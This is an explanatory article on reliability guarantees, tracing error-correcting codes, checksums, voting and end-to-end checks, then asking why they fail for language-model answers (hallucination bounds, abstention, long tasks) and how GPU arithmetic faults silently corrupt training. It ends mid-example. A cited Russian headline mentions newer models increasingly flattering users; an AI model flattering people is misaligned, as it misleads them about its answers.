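# Reliability guarantees for machine learning outputs where error correction does not apply

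## How do error-correcting memory, checksums and retransmission make computers trustworthy?

A reliability guarantee is a claim about how often a system will produce a wrong result, together with grounds for believing it. Computer engineers have good guarantees for storing and moving data. The machine keeps redundant information with the data and uses it to detect hardware errors and often to repair them. Machine learning models, the programs behind chatbots and image classifiers, run on the same hardware and get the same protection. But a model can give a wrong answer even when the hardware makes no errors, and error correction does nothing about that. Whether anyone can offer a comparable guarantee for a model's answers depends on why the methods that protect data work.

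A fault is a departure of hardware or software from its intended operation. The standard example is a flipped bit, a stored 0 that turns into a 1 or the reverse. Flips are common. *RangeGuard* (Ko, Yeon and colleagues, 2026) compares field measurements from two large operators. Memory chips of the common DDR4 type averaged 0.07 errors per device per month in ByteDance's fleet of 100,000 servers, while stacked HBM2 memory averaged 35 in a Huawei study of 15,000 accelerators. Airbus (2025) warned in November of that year that intense solar radiation could corrupt data critical to the flight controls of its A320 family. Fortune's *Airbus warns A320 fleet needs software fix after incident* (2025) reports that the warning followed an incident involving a JetBlue aircraft and that the fleet numbers about 6,000 jets. Networks split data into small blocks called packets, which can also arrive damaged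 or not at all.

Still, people don't add up a spreadsheet column twice in case a bit flipped the first time, and they are mostly right not to.

### Parity and Hamming's code

The simplest protection is a parity bit. For example, the four data bits 1011 contain three 1s, so the machine appends another 1 to make the count even and stores 10111. If any one of the five bits flips, the count becomes odd and a simple circuit can detect the error. The circuit can't identify which bit flipped, and it can't detect two flips because they leave the count even.

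Hamming (1950), in *Error Detecting and Error Correcting Codes*, wanted computers to correct errors as well as detect them. Bell Telephone Laboratories, where he worked, had built a pair of relay computers with 8,900 relays between them, and two or three relays failed per day. The machines checked themselves, so these failures put no undetected errors into the results. But they ran unattended at night and over weekends, and a detected failure often halted the computation. A machine that could locate the incorrect bit could flip it and continue.

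Hamming's seven-bit code uses three overlapping parity checks. In positions numbered 1 to 7, positions 3, 5, 6 and 7 hold the data, and positions 1, 2 and 4 hold check bits, each chosen so that its group of positions contains an even number of 1s. For the data 1011, the check bits are 0, 1 and 0, and the full codeword is 0110011. If position 5 flips, the word becomes 0110111, and the decoder repeats the three checks on it.

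| Check bit at | Positions covered | Bits as stored | Bits after the flip | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 3, 5, 7 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 1, 1 | fails (1) |
| 2 | 2, 3, 6, 7 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | passes (0) |
| 4 | 4, 5, 6, 7 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 1, 1 | fails (1) |

The results, read from the bottom row up, form 101, which is binary for 5, the position of the flipped bit. This works because each position is included in exactly those checks whose numbers add up to it (5 is 4 + 1), so every position has its own pattern of failures, and 000 means there is no error. The decoder then flips the bit in position 5 back.

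Hamming also explained this geometrically. Seven bits can form 128 patterns, of which only 16 are codewords. The distance between two patterns is the number of places in which they differ. Any two codewords are at least three apart, so after one flip the damaged pattern is still closer to its original codeword than to any other, and the decoder corrects it to the nearest codeword. Each codeword and its seven neighbours at distance one make eight patterns, and 16 × 8 = 128, so every pattern is either a codeword or one flip away from one.

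Because the codewords are packed so tightly, the decoder will find one near whatever arrives, even when the damage exceeds what the code can correct. Suppose positions 5 and 6 both flip. The checks now give 011, or 3, so the decoder flips position 3, which was correct, and creates a third error. The result, 0100101, is a valid codeword for the data 0101, so the errors go undetected.

### Memory that corrects one flip and detects two

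Hamming's remedy was to add a parity bit covering the whole word. If one bit flips, the total number of 1s becomes odd, and the original checks locate the error. If two bits flip, the total stays even but the original checks fail. A single flip can't produce that combination, so the hardware can stop and report an error it can't correct. Engineers call this a SEC-DED code, for single-error correction and double-error detection.

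Three flipped bits make this code return the wrong data. Suppose positions 5, 6 and 7 flip in the same codeword, 0110011, whose extra parity bit is 0. The overall count is odd, as it is after a single flip, and the original checks read 100, so the decoder flips position 4. The result is 0111100, the valid codeword for 1100. The stored 11 has become 12, and the memory has logged a successful correction.

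The same scheme needs proportionally fewer check bits as the word grows. k check bits can form 2^k patterns, and there must be a different pattern for an error in each position and one for no error. For 64 data bits, seven check bits are enough, because 2^7 = 128 exceeds 64 + 7 + 1 = 72, and the overall parity bit brings the total to eight. Server memory commonly stores 64 data bits with 8 check bits, an overhead of 12.5 per cent.

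Suppose each of the 72 bits flips with probability one in a billion between one reading of the word and the next, independently of the others. There are 2,556 ways to choose two bits out of 72, so the chance of a double flip is about 2.6 × 10^-15. There are 59,640 ways to choose three, so the chance of a triple flip is about 6 × 10^-23. The memory therefore corrects nearly all errors, very occasionally halts, and almost never returns bad data. Flips left uncorrected would accumulate in the same word, so *Selection of Cyclic Redundancy Code and Checksum Algorithms* (Koopman, Driscoll and Hall, 2015), a study for the US Federal Aviation Administration, includes scrubbing, the periodic clearing of accumulated faults, among the things a designer must plan for.

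### Checksums, and sending it again

A network receiver can often detect damaged data and get another copy instead of repairing it, because the sender still has the original. Detecting errors takes fewer extra bits than correcting them.

A checksum is a short number computed from the data and sent along with it. The receiver repeats the computation and checks that the results match. In TCP, the protocol that manages many internet connections, the sender adds up the packet in 16-bit blocks and attaches a 16-bit value derived from the sum. Addition is quick, but the sum doesn't depend on order, so the checksum can't detect that two blocks have been swapped. A cyclic redundancy check, or CRC, instead treats the message as one long binary number, divides it by a fixed divisor using arithmetic without carries, and attaches the remainder. For example, with the data 1101 and the divisor 1011, the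 remainder is 001 and the sender transmits 1101001. The receiver divides what arrives by the same divisor, and a nonzero remainder means the message was damaged.

A checker is any procedure that accepts or rejects a proposed result, and its false acceptance rate is the probability that it accepts a wrong one. If a fault scrambles a message thoroughly, this rate can be found by simple counting and hardly depends on which of these methods is used. An n-bit check field has 2^n possible values, only one of which matches, so random damage passes with a probability of about 2^-n, which is one in 65,536 for 16 bits and one in 4.3 billion for 32.

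A CRC detects light damage far more reliably than chance because its codewords, like Hamming's, keep a minimum distance from each other. For example, a 16-bit CRC with minimum distance four catches every pattern of one, two or three flips in a 1,000-bit codeword. If bits flip independently with probability 10^-8, the chance that four flip is about 4 × 10^-22. Koopman and colleagues point out that each further step of distance multiplies the probability of an undetected error by roughly the bit error rate. They also found that designers often choose poor checksums because they copy them from existing systems, assuming that widely used ones must be good.

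When a packet fails its check, the receiver discards it, and the sender, receiving no acknowledgement, transmits it again. Suppose each transmission suffers damage with probability d and the checker's false acceptance rate is a. The probability that the accepted copy is damaged is then da / (1 − d(1 − a)), or approximately da. With one packet in a thousand damaged and a 16-bit check, this is about one in 65 million. Retransmission corrects only the damage that the check catches, so the checker's false acceptance rate limits how reliable the final result can be.

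### Voting, and von Neumann's threshold

Parity and checksums protect data that should stay the same, but computation changes data, so a machine has nothing to compare the output with unless it does the work more than once. The usual method is to run three copies of a circuit on the same input and take the majority output.

If each of the three copies fails with probability p, and the failures are independent (knowing that one copy has failed does not change the probability that another has), the majority vote is wrong with probability 3p² − 2p³. This is the sum of 3p²(1 − p), the probability that exactly two copies fail, and p³, the probability that all three do. For p = 0.01 the sum is 0.000298, so tripling the hardware cuts the failure rate by a factor of about 34. Voting does not change the failure rate at p = 0.5, and it increases the rate when p is higher.

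Voting is much less reliable when the copies don't fail independently. Suppose that a tenth of each copy's failures come from something all three share, such as the power supply. The vote then fails about 0.00124 of the time, four times as often as before, and most of those failures come from the shared cause. Engineers call it a common-mode failure when several redundant copies fail together on the same input. Running one program three times is the extreme case, since all three runs share every bug.

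The voter is itself a circuit and can fail too, a difficulty that von Neumann (1952), in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, put at the centre of his analysis. Let each majority element misfire with probability ε, and let each of its three inputs be wrong with probability at most η. The output is then wrong with probability at most

ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³).

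When the output goes through repeated rounds of tripling and voting, the final error rate depends on ε, the chance that an element misfires. If ε is below 1/6 and the inputs start out better than a coin toss, the error rate settles at roughly ε + 3ε². Elements that misfire 8 per cent of the time give a system that errs about 10 per cent of the time, however many rounds there are. If ε is 1/6 or more, each round pushes the error rate towards one half, and the output ends up unrelated to the input.

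With the most favourable wiring, the limit on ε, each component's probability of error, is one sixth. For the argument to work for any circuit, von Neumann needed ε below 0.0073. He then gave a different construction, multiplexing, with a threshold of 0.0107. It carries every signal on a bundle of wires, which counts as a 1 if at least 93 per cent of the wires are on and as a 0 if at most 7 per cent are. After each operation, a restoring stage pushes the bundle back towards all on or all off. With ε at 0.005, a bundle of 1,000 wires malfunctions about 3 per cent of the time, and a bundle of 10,000 less than once in a billion operations. A designer can therefore make the system as reliable as desired by using larger bundles, without improving the components.

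Von Neumann called both methods impractical for the technology of the day because they needed so many components. A machine with 2,500 vacuum tubes that was to run for eight hours between errors needed each line replicated 14,000 times. Repeated tripling was even worse, since a calculation 160 steps deep would have needed more components than the universe has electrons. The principle that survived is that unreliable parts can make a reliable machine if their error rate is below a threshold and there is enough redundancy.

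Von Neumann's design also assumes that components fail independently. He wrote that it would be a good deal more realistic to let malfunctions depend on one another and on the state of the network, but he adopted the simpler assumption "for the present occasion". The design relies on independent errors within each bundle of wires, but wires that branch from a common source carry the same error. He therefore had to shuffle the wires before each restoring stage to scatter the errors, and he warned that they could otherwise accumulate. He also conceded that it was unrealistic to use a single fixed malfunction probability, ε, for every element at all times.

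### Where the damage really happens

By the late 1990s, a typical internet packet had two layers of protection, TCP's 16-bit checksum and, on each link along the way, usually a 32-bit CRC. In *When the CRC and TCP Checksum Disagree* (2000), Jonathan Stone and Craig Partridge examined two years of recorded traffic and found that between one packet in 1,100 and one in 32,000 failed the TCP checksum, even though the CRCs on those links should have missed only about one error in 4 billion. In one hour-long test, the rate reached one in 400.

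The mathematics of the CRC was sound, but the packets were damaged where no CRC covered them, in the memory of routers and in the hardware and software of the computers at either end. When a router forwarded a corrupted packet, it computed a new CRC over the corrupted contents, so the packet passed the next machine's check. Stone and Partridge collected nearly 500,000 bad packets and could suggest causes for about half of them, from memory faults to bugs in TCP itself. They estimated that between one packet in 16 million and one in 10 billion also got past the TCP checksum. The networks they measured are long gone, and encrypted connections now add a much stronger check, but the finding that errors came from places the error model had left out does not depend on the age of the equipment.

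In the early 1980s, Saltzer, Reed and Clark had already explained in *End-to-End Arguments in System Design* why this was bound to happen. In their example, a program moves a file from computer A to computer B. A reads the file from its disk and splits it into packets, the network carries them, and B reassembles them and writes the file to its own disk. A careful designer has to consider five possible faults: the disk may return bad data; the software may make a mistake while copying; the processor or its memory may have a momentary fault; the network may drop, alter or duplicate packets; and either computer may crash halfway through. A network with flawless delivery removes only one of these, so the program still has to deal with the other four.

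"End-to-End Arguments in System Design" proposes checking a file after it has been copied from computer A to computer B. The file is stored with a checksum. Once B has written the file, it reads the copy back from its own disk, recomputes the checksum and sends the value to A, which compares it with the original. If the two differ, the transfer starts again. This catches damage from the disk, the copying software or the network, and nobody has to list the possible causes in advance. Lower-level checks then serve only to save time, though they can save a lot. If a network loses one packet in a hundred and a file fills a thousand packets, all of them arrive on the same attempt about once in 23,000 tries, so resending lost packets one by one is much faster than resending the whole file.

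Saltzer and colleagues also describe what happens without the final check. At M.I.T., several local networks used a checksum on every hop, so programmers assumed that transmission was reliable. One gateway developed a fault that swapped a pair of bytes about once in every million bytes while copying data between buffers, a step the checksums did not cover. Source files of an operating system passed through that gateway repeatedly, and some were corrupted. Their owners had to compare them by hand with old printed listings.

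Large data services now follow the advice. *Globus Service Enhancements for Exascale Applications and Facilities* (2025) describes a file transfer service that computes a checksum at the source, re-reads the file after writing it at the destination, and repeats the transfer if the two values differ. Mismatches are rare and often come in bursts from faulty equipment. *Design and Evaluation of a Simple Data Interface for Efficient Data Transfer* (2020) cites a measurement of at least one checksum failure per 1.26 terabytes moved between storage systems. This rate is probably too high, because it also counts files that somebody edited during the transfer.

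An end-to-end check compares the copy with a reference value, which is either the known correct value or redundant information derived from it. Here the reference is the checksum of A's file. The check can establish, with a very small chance of error, that B's copy matches A's file. If A's file contained a mistake before anyone computed the checksum, B's copy will contain the same mistake.

### How far the guarantee reaches

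All the figures above are probabilities that depend on an error model, which is a stated assumption about which errors occur, how often, and how they depend on each other. The figure of 6 × 10^-23 for three flips in a memory word is based on the assumption that bits flip one at a time and independently of their neighbours. That assumption was reasonable when stray radiation caused most flips, but according to *Cerberus* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026), it fits modern memory less well. Neighbouring cells share driver circuits, and one failing driver can corrupt 8 to 32 bits in a single access, depending on the design. The probability of such a fault can't be calculated by cubing the probability of a single flip.

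One layer of protection can also make another less effective. Many memory chips now have their own small error-correcting code, in addition to the one in the memory controller. Kim and colleagues cite earlier work on a chip-level code that corrects single flips, combined with SEC-DED in the controller. The chip's decoder turned about 45 per cent of double flips into triple flips, and the controller then "corrected" about 55 per cent of those into valid but wrong data. The controller alone would have detected the original double flip. This produces silent data corruption, in which a hardware fault changes a result without raising an alarm.

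Checksums have the same dependence. Koopman and colleagues state that their results assume random, independent bit errors and may not hold when a hardware fault inside a network produces patterned ones. The blog post *32-bit CRCs might be insufficient for WiFi* (2024) gives an example from radio links. Mohit Balany and Craig Partridge, who also worked on the TCP study, injected faults into a WiFi network, partly using aluminium foil, and some of the faults went undetected by the standard 32-bit CRC. The post adds that a different 32-bit CRC might handle errors with that pattern better, but the experiment did not test this.

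Computers still deserve their reputation for reliability. The remaining risk from faults that the error models describe is tiny. When a new kind of fault appears, engineers can measure it and design a code for it because they always know what the data should have been.

### Models, sampling and accuracy

A machine learning model is a mathematical function with a large number of adjustable parameters, or weights. Training repeatedly makes small changes to the weights to improve the model's output on many examples. The trained weights are ordinary data, which memory and networks protect like any other file, and running the model is ordinary arithmetic.

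The arithmetic usually produces a probability distribution over possible outputs. An image classifier assigns a probability to each label it has learned. A language model assigns one to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats. Picking at random according to these probabilities is called sampling. It is why the same question can get different answers.

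A setting called temperature, T, controls how often the model picks lower-scoring options. The model gives every option i a score z_i, and the option's probability is exp(z_i / T) divided by the sum of that expression over all options. For three options with scores 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities at T = 1 are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The top option's probability rises to 0.87 at T = 0.5 and falls to 0.51 at T = 2. As T approaches zero, the model always picks the top option. This makes its output repeatable, at least in principle, but no more correct, because if the top option is wrong, the model gives the same wrong answer every time. A wrong answer here means an output that is incorrect for the task, whether or not a fault occurred in computing it. The 0.67 is the share of the time that sampling would choose the option, not the probability that the option is true.

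Accuracy, the usual measure of a model's quality, is the fraction of correct outputs on a test set of questions with known answers that were not used in training. Ko and colleagues, for example, score an image classifier by how often its top label for a picture is right, and language models on four-way multiple-choice questions, where random guessing would average 0.25. A model that answers 900 of 1,000 test questions correctly has an accuracy of 0.9, with a standard error of about one percentage point from the random selection of questions. This figure is an average over questions like those in the test, so it could describe a model that occasionally fails on every kind of question, or one that is always right on most kinds and always wrong on the kinds that make up the remaining tenth of the questions.

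## Which assumptions of error correction fail for a model's answers?

Error correction works for stored and transmitted data because five assumptions hold, at least approximately. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) includes a question that can be used to test all five. The researchers asked a language model, DeepSeek-V3, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the correct date is in autumn.

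| Assumption | When it fails for a model's answers | What can restore it |
|---|---|---|
| A correct value existed first, and the redundancy derives from it | Always, unless the model only copies the answer | Copying from a trusted record |
| Errors follow a known error model | Always in open-ended use | In part, measurement on a narrow, fixed task |
| Errors are unrelated to the content | Always | Nothing known in general |
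| A cheap test separates right from wrong | For some tasks, including most questions of obscure fact | Choosing or reshaping the task so that a test exists |
| A retry gives a fresh chance of success | For some questions, mainly where the model lacks the information | New information, such as a search result |

### Five assumptions and one birthday

A memory controller computes its check bits while it still has the correct data. When a model is asked for a person's birthday, the correct date exists on a birth certificate, but nobody has computed check bits from it and sent them with the question. Freeman, Kicklighter and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Epistemic Stability*, a study of industrial uses, point out that the truth is usually unavailable when a model answers a new question, so a test score gives only an expected error rate. A developer can supply a reference value by having the system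 copy the date from a register. An end-to-end check can then confirm that the copy matches the register, so the answer is as accurate as the register's entry.

Engineers can measure how often bits flip and calculate what a code will miss. A model's accuracy doesn't support that kind of calculation, because it is an average that changes when users ask a different mix of questions. An error model is more plausible for a narrow job. *The Architecture of Errors* (Arbuzov, Mosbacker and colleagues, 2026) argues that no finite set of remedies covers every way a model can fail across all possible uses, but that failures repeat when the tasks, tools, data sources and standards of acceptance stay fixed. It cites a catalogue that sorts the failures of 83 models on 35 datasets into 17 categories, and a study of short programs in which two Python error types made up 86 per cent of failures. That figure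 is less impressive than it looks because one of the two types, AssertionError, is what Python reports when a program's output fails a test, so it mostly means "wrong answer". Both sources give each category's share of the errors, not how often errors occur.

Stray radiation is equally likely to hit any memory cell, but a model's wrong answers concentrate on particular questions, and everyone who asks one of those questions is likely to get a wrong answer. Models rarely get Einstein's birthday wrong, because it appears many times in their training data, but they are more likely to get Kalai's wrong. Von Neumann could scatter errors that had a common source by shuffling the wires in a bundle, but there is no obvious equivalent for errors caused by gaps in the training data.

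A simple test for the birthday could check the format. It would reject 32-13 but accept every real date, so it couldn't tell the right date from a wrong one. Doing that requires a record of the birth, and anyone who has the record doesn't need the model. Answers to some other tasks are easier to check. For example, anyone can test a proposed factorisation of a large number by multiplying the factors.

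Retransmission works because the sender still has the original message. A second request to a model draws another sample from the same probability distribution, or repeats the first answer if the temperature is zero. If each attempt at the birthday were a random guess among 365 dates, 100 attempts would include the right one about 24 per cent of the time, but nobody could tell which attempt was right. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) separates knowledge gaps, where every sample fails the same way, from slips in reasoning, which vary from sample to sample. "The same way" is too strong, because the three birthdays show that a gap can produce a different wrong answer each time. The distinction is still useful because retrying, or voting over many samples, can correct a slip in reasoning, while a knowledge gap needs information from another source.

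### A wrong answer is more like a design fault

Suppose a computer stores the third answer, 01-01, as text. The character 0 is 00110000 in binary and the character 1 is 00110001, so a single flipped bit can turn 01-01 into 01-11, or 1 November, which is in autumn, unlike the original answer. Even if 1 November were the right date, error-correcting memory would detect the flip and change the answer back to 1 January.

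The hardware correctly preserves what the model produced. A gap in the model is more like a design fault in software, a mistake that is in every copy of the program and causes a failure whenever an input triggers it. A checksum on the program file only verifies that the file, including the mistake, was copied correctly. Similarly, if a company copies a model's weights to a thousand servers, every server has the same gap.

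The comparison isn't perfect. A programmer can often find the faulty line of code and correct it against a specification, a precise statement of what counts as a correct output, but a model's weights have no line for Kalai's birthday. Sampling also makes a model's wrong answers vary from run to run, so they look like random hardware faults and retrying seems more promising than it is.

### Is the difference only one of degree?

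Memory also returns wrong data, but very rarely. A model differs from memory in more than its failure rate, although that difference is large (0.1 compared with 10^-23).

A model with an accuracy of 0.9 does have a 0.1 probability of error on a question picked at random from the same source as the test questions. But redundancy lowers that probability as it does in hardware only if the model's errors are independent across attempts. One more check bit halves the chance that random damage passes a checksum, whatever the message contains. Suppose, generously, that the model has a perfect checker that rejects every wrong answer. If each attempt had an independent 0.9 chance of success, six attempts would leave one failure in a million. If a model with the same accuracy were always wrong on the same tenth of questions, its failure rate would stay at 0.1 however many attempts it made.

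So the objection holds for tasks where attempts vary and a good checker exists. Conventional error correction also depends on its assumptions, since a memory code designed for independent bit flips loses its guarantee when neighbouring bits fail together.

### Why some facts produce errors at a predictable rate

In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. The result is a base model, which developers then adjust in post-training. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved a lower limit on how often a base model hallucinates, meaning it generates a plausible but false statement. The limit concerns arbitrary facts, which no rule predicts. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) gives the example of the novel *The Shining*'s publication date, 1977, which a model can learn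 only from texts that mention it. The limit doesn't apply to facts that follow from a rule, such as 572 being less than 120,523.

The proof uses an estimate that goes back to Alan Turing. Suppose a collection contains 1,000 mentions of birthdays, and 200 of them are the only mention of that person's birthday. Then the chance that the next mention will be of a birthday not yet in the collection is about 200 in 1,000, or 20 per cent. A base model that predicts such text well has to put about 20 per cent of its probability on birthdays it has never seen. Its training data doesn't show which dates are right for these people, and only one of 365 dates is right for each person, so nearly all of that 20 per cent goes to false statements.

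This depends on calibration, the match between a predictor's probabilities and actual frequencies. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 30 per cent of the days with a 30 per cent forecast. With at least 99 per cent probability over the choice of training data, Kalai and Vempala's simplest bound is

hallucination rate ≥ M − miscalibration − 300F/H − 7/√n.

M is the number of facts that appear exactly once in the training data, divided by n, the number of training documents. F is the number of facts of the relevant kind, and H is the number of plausible falsehoods. The proof assumes that the documents are independent samples from one source, that each contains at most one such fact and no falsehoods, and that all unseen statements are on average equally likely to be true. Real training data contains errors, which should make the model's errors more frequent.

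Kalai and colleagues extended the result to models that receive a question and may answer "I don't know". Their bound is

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

Here s is the share of the N training examples whose question appears once with an answer, E is the smallest number of wrong answers any question has (364 for birthdays), and δ is miscalibration. With s = 0.2, the bound is 0.19 − δ for a billion examples but only 0.08 − δ for a million, because the correction for sample size is much larger with fewer examples. The paper also gives an algorithm with an error rate close to s, so the bound can't be raised by much.

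Pretraining tends to keep δ small, because if scaling the model's higher probabilities up or down would improve its predictions, training has not yet reached a minimum. In experiments for *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) found that the exact coefficients varied with the type of model, its capacity and the data, so they relied only on the qualitative relation between hallucination, facts seen once and miscalibration. The formula is better as an explanation than as a way to predict a particular model's error rate.

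The bound also doesn't explain why models became notorious for inventing references, since books and articles are usually mentioned several times in the training data. Kalai and Vempala suggested that one cause may be limited model capacity, which better models could overcome. That seems to be happening. A Stanford study, described in Губайловский's Russian-language news report *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*, found that the newest models almost never invent references.

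### How abstaining escapes the bound

A program that answers a fixed list of questions from a database and otherwise outputs "I don't know" never hallucinates, provided the database is right. This is consistent with the theorem because the program is badly calibrated as a predictor of text. Post-training can also worsen a language model's calibration. On a multiple-choice exam, OpenAI's GPT-4 was well calibrated before post-training and less so afterwards.

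In hardware terms, abstaining is error detection without correction, like Hamming's relay computers halting overnight. It needs some sign that an answer is a guess. A base model's probabilities can't pick out the right birthday, but if they are spread thinly over many dates, repeated samples will disagree. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, used this in a test on 4,326 factual questions. Each model answered twice, then judged whether its two answers were consistent, and abstained if they weren't. The published scores imply these results, in per cent of all questions:

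| Model | Correct, without the check | Correct, with it | Wrong, without the check | Wrong, with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 61 | 28 | 9 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 42 | 44 | 14 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 36 | 47 | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 34 | 30 | 20 |

Wrong answers fell by about two thirds for three of the models and by a third for Claude Opus 4.5, but every model also lost correct answers. The remaining wrong answers had passed the consistency check, so a retry would presumably have repeated the mistake in most cases.

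That loss matters because developers compare models by accuracy, which scores abstentions and wrong answers alike as zero. A random guess at a birthday earns 1/365 of a point on average, so guessing always scores at least as well as abstaining. OpenAI's o4-mini narrowly beat GPT-5-mini on this measure by answering nearly everything, although more than three quarters of its answers were wrong. Kalai and colleagues propose penalising wrong answers and stating the penalty in the question. If a wrong answer loses nine points, a random birthday guess loses 8.97 points on average, and answering improves the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds 90 per cent.

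The rates have since fallen a long way. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) reports that the Google model had a hallucination rate of 4.2 per cent on a November 2026 benchmark of factual questions, the lowest among models that answered at least 45 per cent correctly. Without such a minimum, a model could reach a rate of zero by declining every question.

Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, show that under Kalai and Vempala's assumptions, a model can't avoid the bound by giving up calibration and still say new things. They define innovation as the probability that a model outputs a statement absent from its training data, and prove that innovation leads to hallucination with high probability, whether or not the model is calibrated. Their bounds don't weaken as the training data grows, unlike one of the original bounds, which had left some hope that enough data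 would solve the problem.

The result is narrower than it sounds because it assumes that all unseen statements are equally likely to be facts, where a "fact" is any statement that the source of the training data could produce. This assumption is reasonable for birthdays but false for arithmetic, where a model that has learned the rules can correctly produce a sum nobody has written down.

### Do small error rates doom long tasks?

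If a task has n steps and each succeeds independently with probability p, the whole task succeeds with probability p^n. At p = 0.99 and n = 100, this is 37 per cent. To finish 100 steps correctly 99 per cent of the time, a model would need p = 0.9999, or one error in 10,000 steps. The best-known version of this argument treats every token as a step, and Arbuzov and colleagues trace it to the AI researcher Yann LeCun, among others. Models write coherent text over many pages, yet under this version a 1,000-token answer with a 1 per cent error rate per token would be entirely correct only about once in 23,000 attempts.

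The formula p^n depends heavily on the assumption that steps fail independently. If each of the 100 steps fails 1 per cent of the time, the share of flawless runs could be as high as 99 per cent, when all the failures fall in the same one run out of every hundred, or as low as zero, when every run contains exactly one failure. Freeman and colleagues therefore treat the formula as an aid to intuition. They suggest that a cascade, in which one early misreading spoils everything after it, can push the true figure below p^n. That seems mistaken, because a cascade adds errors only to a run that has already failed.

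*Beyond Exponential Decay* argues that most of the risk of error lies in a few key tokens. It cites measurements that only about 9 per cent of tokens in ordinary text depend on distant context, treats these as the key tokens, and argues that the error rate of the rest approaches zero. If every token in a 1,000-token text had a 1 per cent error rate, the chance of a flawless text would be 0.004 per cent. If only the 90 key tokens had that error rate and the rest had none, the chance would be 40 per cent. But if the share stays at 9 per cent, a text of 10,000 tokens has 900 key tokens and is flawless about once in 8,500 attempts. The chance still falls exponentially with length, though about eleven times more slowly. For the decline to be slower than exponential, the number of key tokens must grow more slowly than the text, which the paper hypothesises but has not measured.

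Repairing errors changes the calculation more directly. If a system detects and fixes nine out of ten of its errors before they do harm, the effective error rate per step drops from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent, and all 100 steps succeed about 90 per cent of the time. Extra steps can also make an answer more reliable. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3. A related model, DeepSeek-R1, which writes out intermediate reasoning, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly answered 1.

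Arbuzov and colleagues (2026) re-examine the studies that found steep declines and conclude that reliability fell with factors such as the number of facts to combine, rather than with length itself. They also cite work in which running a program and returning the error messages to the model resolved most logic errors in code. They concede that long tasks remain hard when the number of difficult decisions grows with the task. Repair also needs something that exposes the mistake. A program with a bug may crash when it runs, but a long biography can give the wrong birthday without contradicting itself.

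## Does error correction still protect the hardware that models run on?

Error-correcting memory protects a number only after storing it. Suppose a faulty multiplier computes 3 × 4 and gets 13. The memory controller calculates check bits for 13, and if a bit flips later, the decoder restores 13. It can't recover 12, because 12 never reached the memory. Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, point out that memory codes can't detect errors that arise during computation or on unprotected communication paths.

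Arithmetic mistakes now seem to be the main source of silent data corruption in AI hardware. Meta (2025) reports about one silent fault per thousand devices, compared with one per million for random bit flips from cosmic rays. Meta gives no time period, so the figure is probably the share of devices with a defect. At that rate, a cluster of 16,000 GPUs would contain about 16 defective ones.

### Faults that come and go

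Two papers from July 2026, both by engineers at ByteDance and university partners, describe such faults in working clusters. In *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*, Lei, Zheng and colleagues (2026) built a monitoring system called AEGIS and ran it during 35 million GPU-hours of training. AEGIS identified 18 incidents on 13 faulty GPUs and slowed training by 0.86 per cent. Only three of the incidents caused a visible failure. That is one incident per 1.9 million GPU-hours overall, or about one every eight days on a cluster of 10,000 GPUs. Altenbernd and colleagues cite a similar estimate from Google of one every week or two while training its Gemini models.

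The true number of faulty GPUs at ByteDance may be higher, because AEGIS checked only a sample of the matrix multiplications to save time. Engineers found one more faulty GPU by other means. Of eight faulty machines that Lei and colleagues examined closely, seven made mistakes in computation. The eighth had a memory fault, a single flipped bit that the error-correcting code should have repaired but didn't.

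The faults were hard to reproduce. On one GPU with a known fault, the researchers ran the same small training program 50 times, and only one run went wrong. They traced the fault to a matrix multiplication, which they then repeated about 920,000 times. The correct result was −8.58 × 10^20, but the GPU occasionally returned a number near zero, a large number with the wrong sign, or infinity. Scaling the inputs up or down could make the errors appear or disappear, so the errors depend on the data, unlike the random bit flips that error-correcting codes for memory assume.

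In *SDCs in the Wild*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 23 defective GPUs from ByteDance's clusters. A quarter of the faults appeared in testing before deployment, a quarter in the first two months of use, a tenth within six months, and 40 per cent after about a year. The researchers attribute this to wear, so a GPU that passes every test on arrival can still become unreliable. Temperatures, clock speeds and the memory's error counts did not predict the faults.

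Zheng and colleagues measure a GPU's occurrence rate by exactly repeating the workload that first raised suspicion and calculating the share of repeats that produce a wrong array of numbers. The rates ranged from 100 per cent to 0.000001 per cent, or one repeat in 100 million. In one case, engineers started ten training runs from the same saved state. In six, the loss (the measure of error that training tries to reduce) suddenly jumped, and not always at the same step. Engineers usually suspect a software bug first and can spend weeks looking for one.

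### Why diagnostic tests miss defective GPUs

Operators can take GPUs out of service and test them for faults, but the two papers report quite different detection rates. Lei and colleagues cite earlier ByteDance work in which the manufacturer's diagnostic tests found about 70 per cent of faulty GPUs in production. In their own trial, such tests found only two of eight faulty machines. All eight had passed strict testing before joining the cluster, so the trial measured how well the tests find faults that similar tests have already missed.

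Zheng and colleagues found that three synthetic tests identified 20, 30 and 37.5 per cent of confirmed defective GPUs. Tests that ran real training workloads did better, finding 10 of the 23 GPUs in the study. These rates depend on which GPUs earlier screening had removed, but all the tests missed enough defective GPUs to make checks during real work worthwhile.

### A checksum for matrix multiplication

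Most of a model's arithmetic is matrix multiplication, and checking it takes little computation. For example, if matrix A has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8), their product AB has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), whose entries add up to 41 and 93 respectively.

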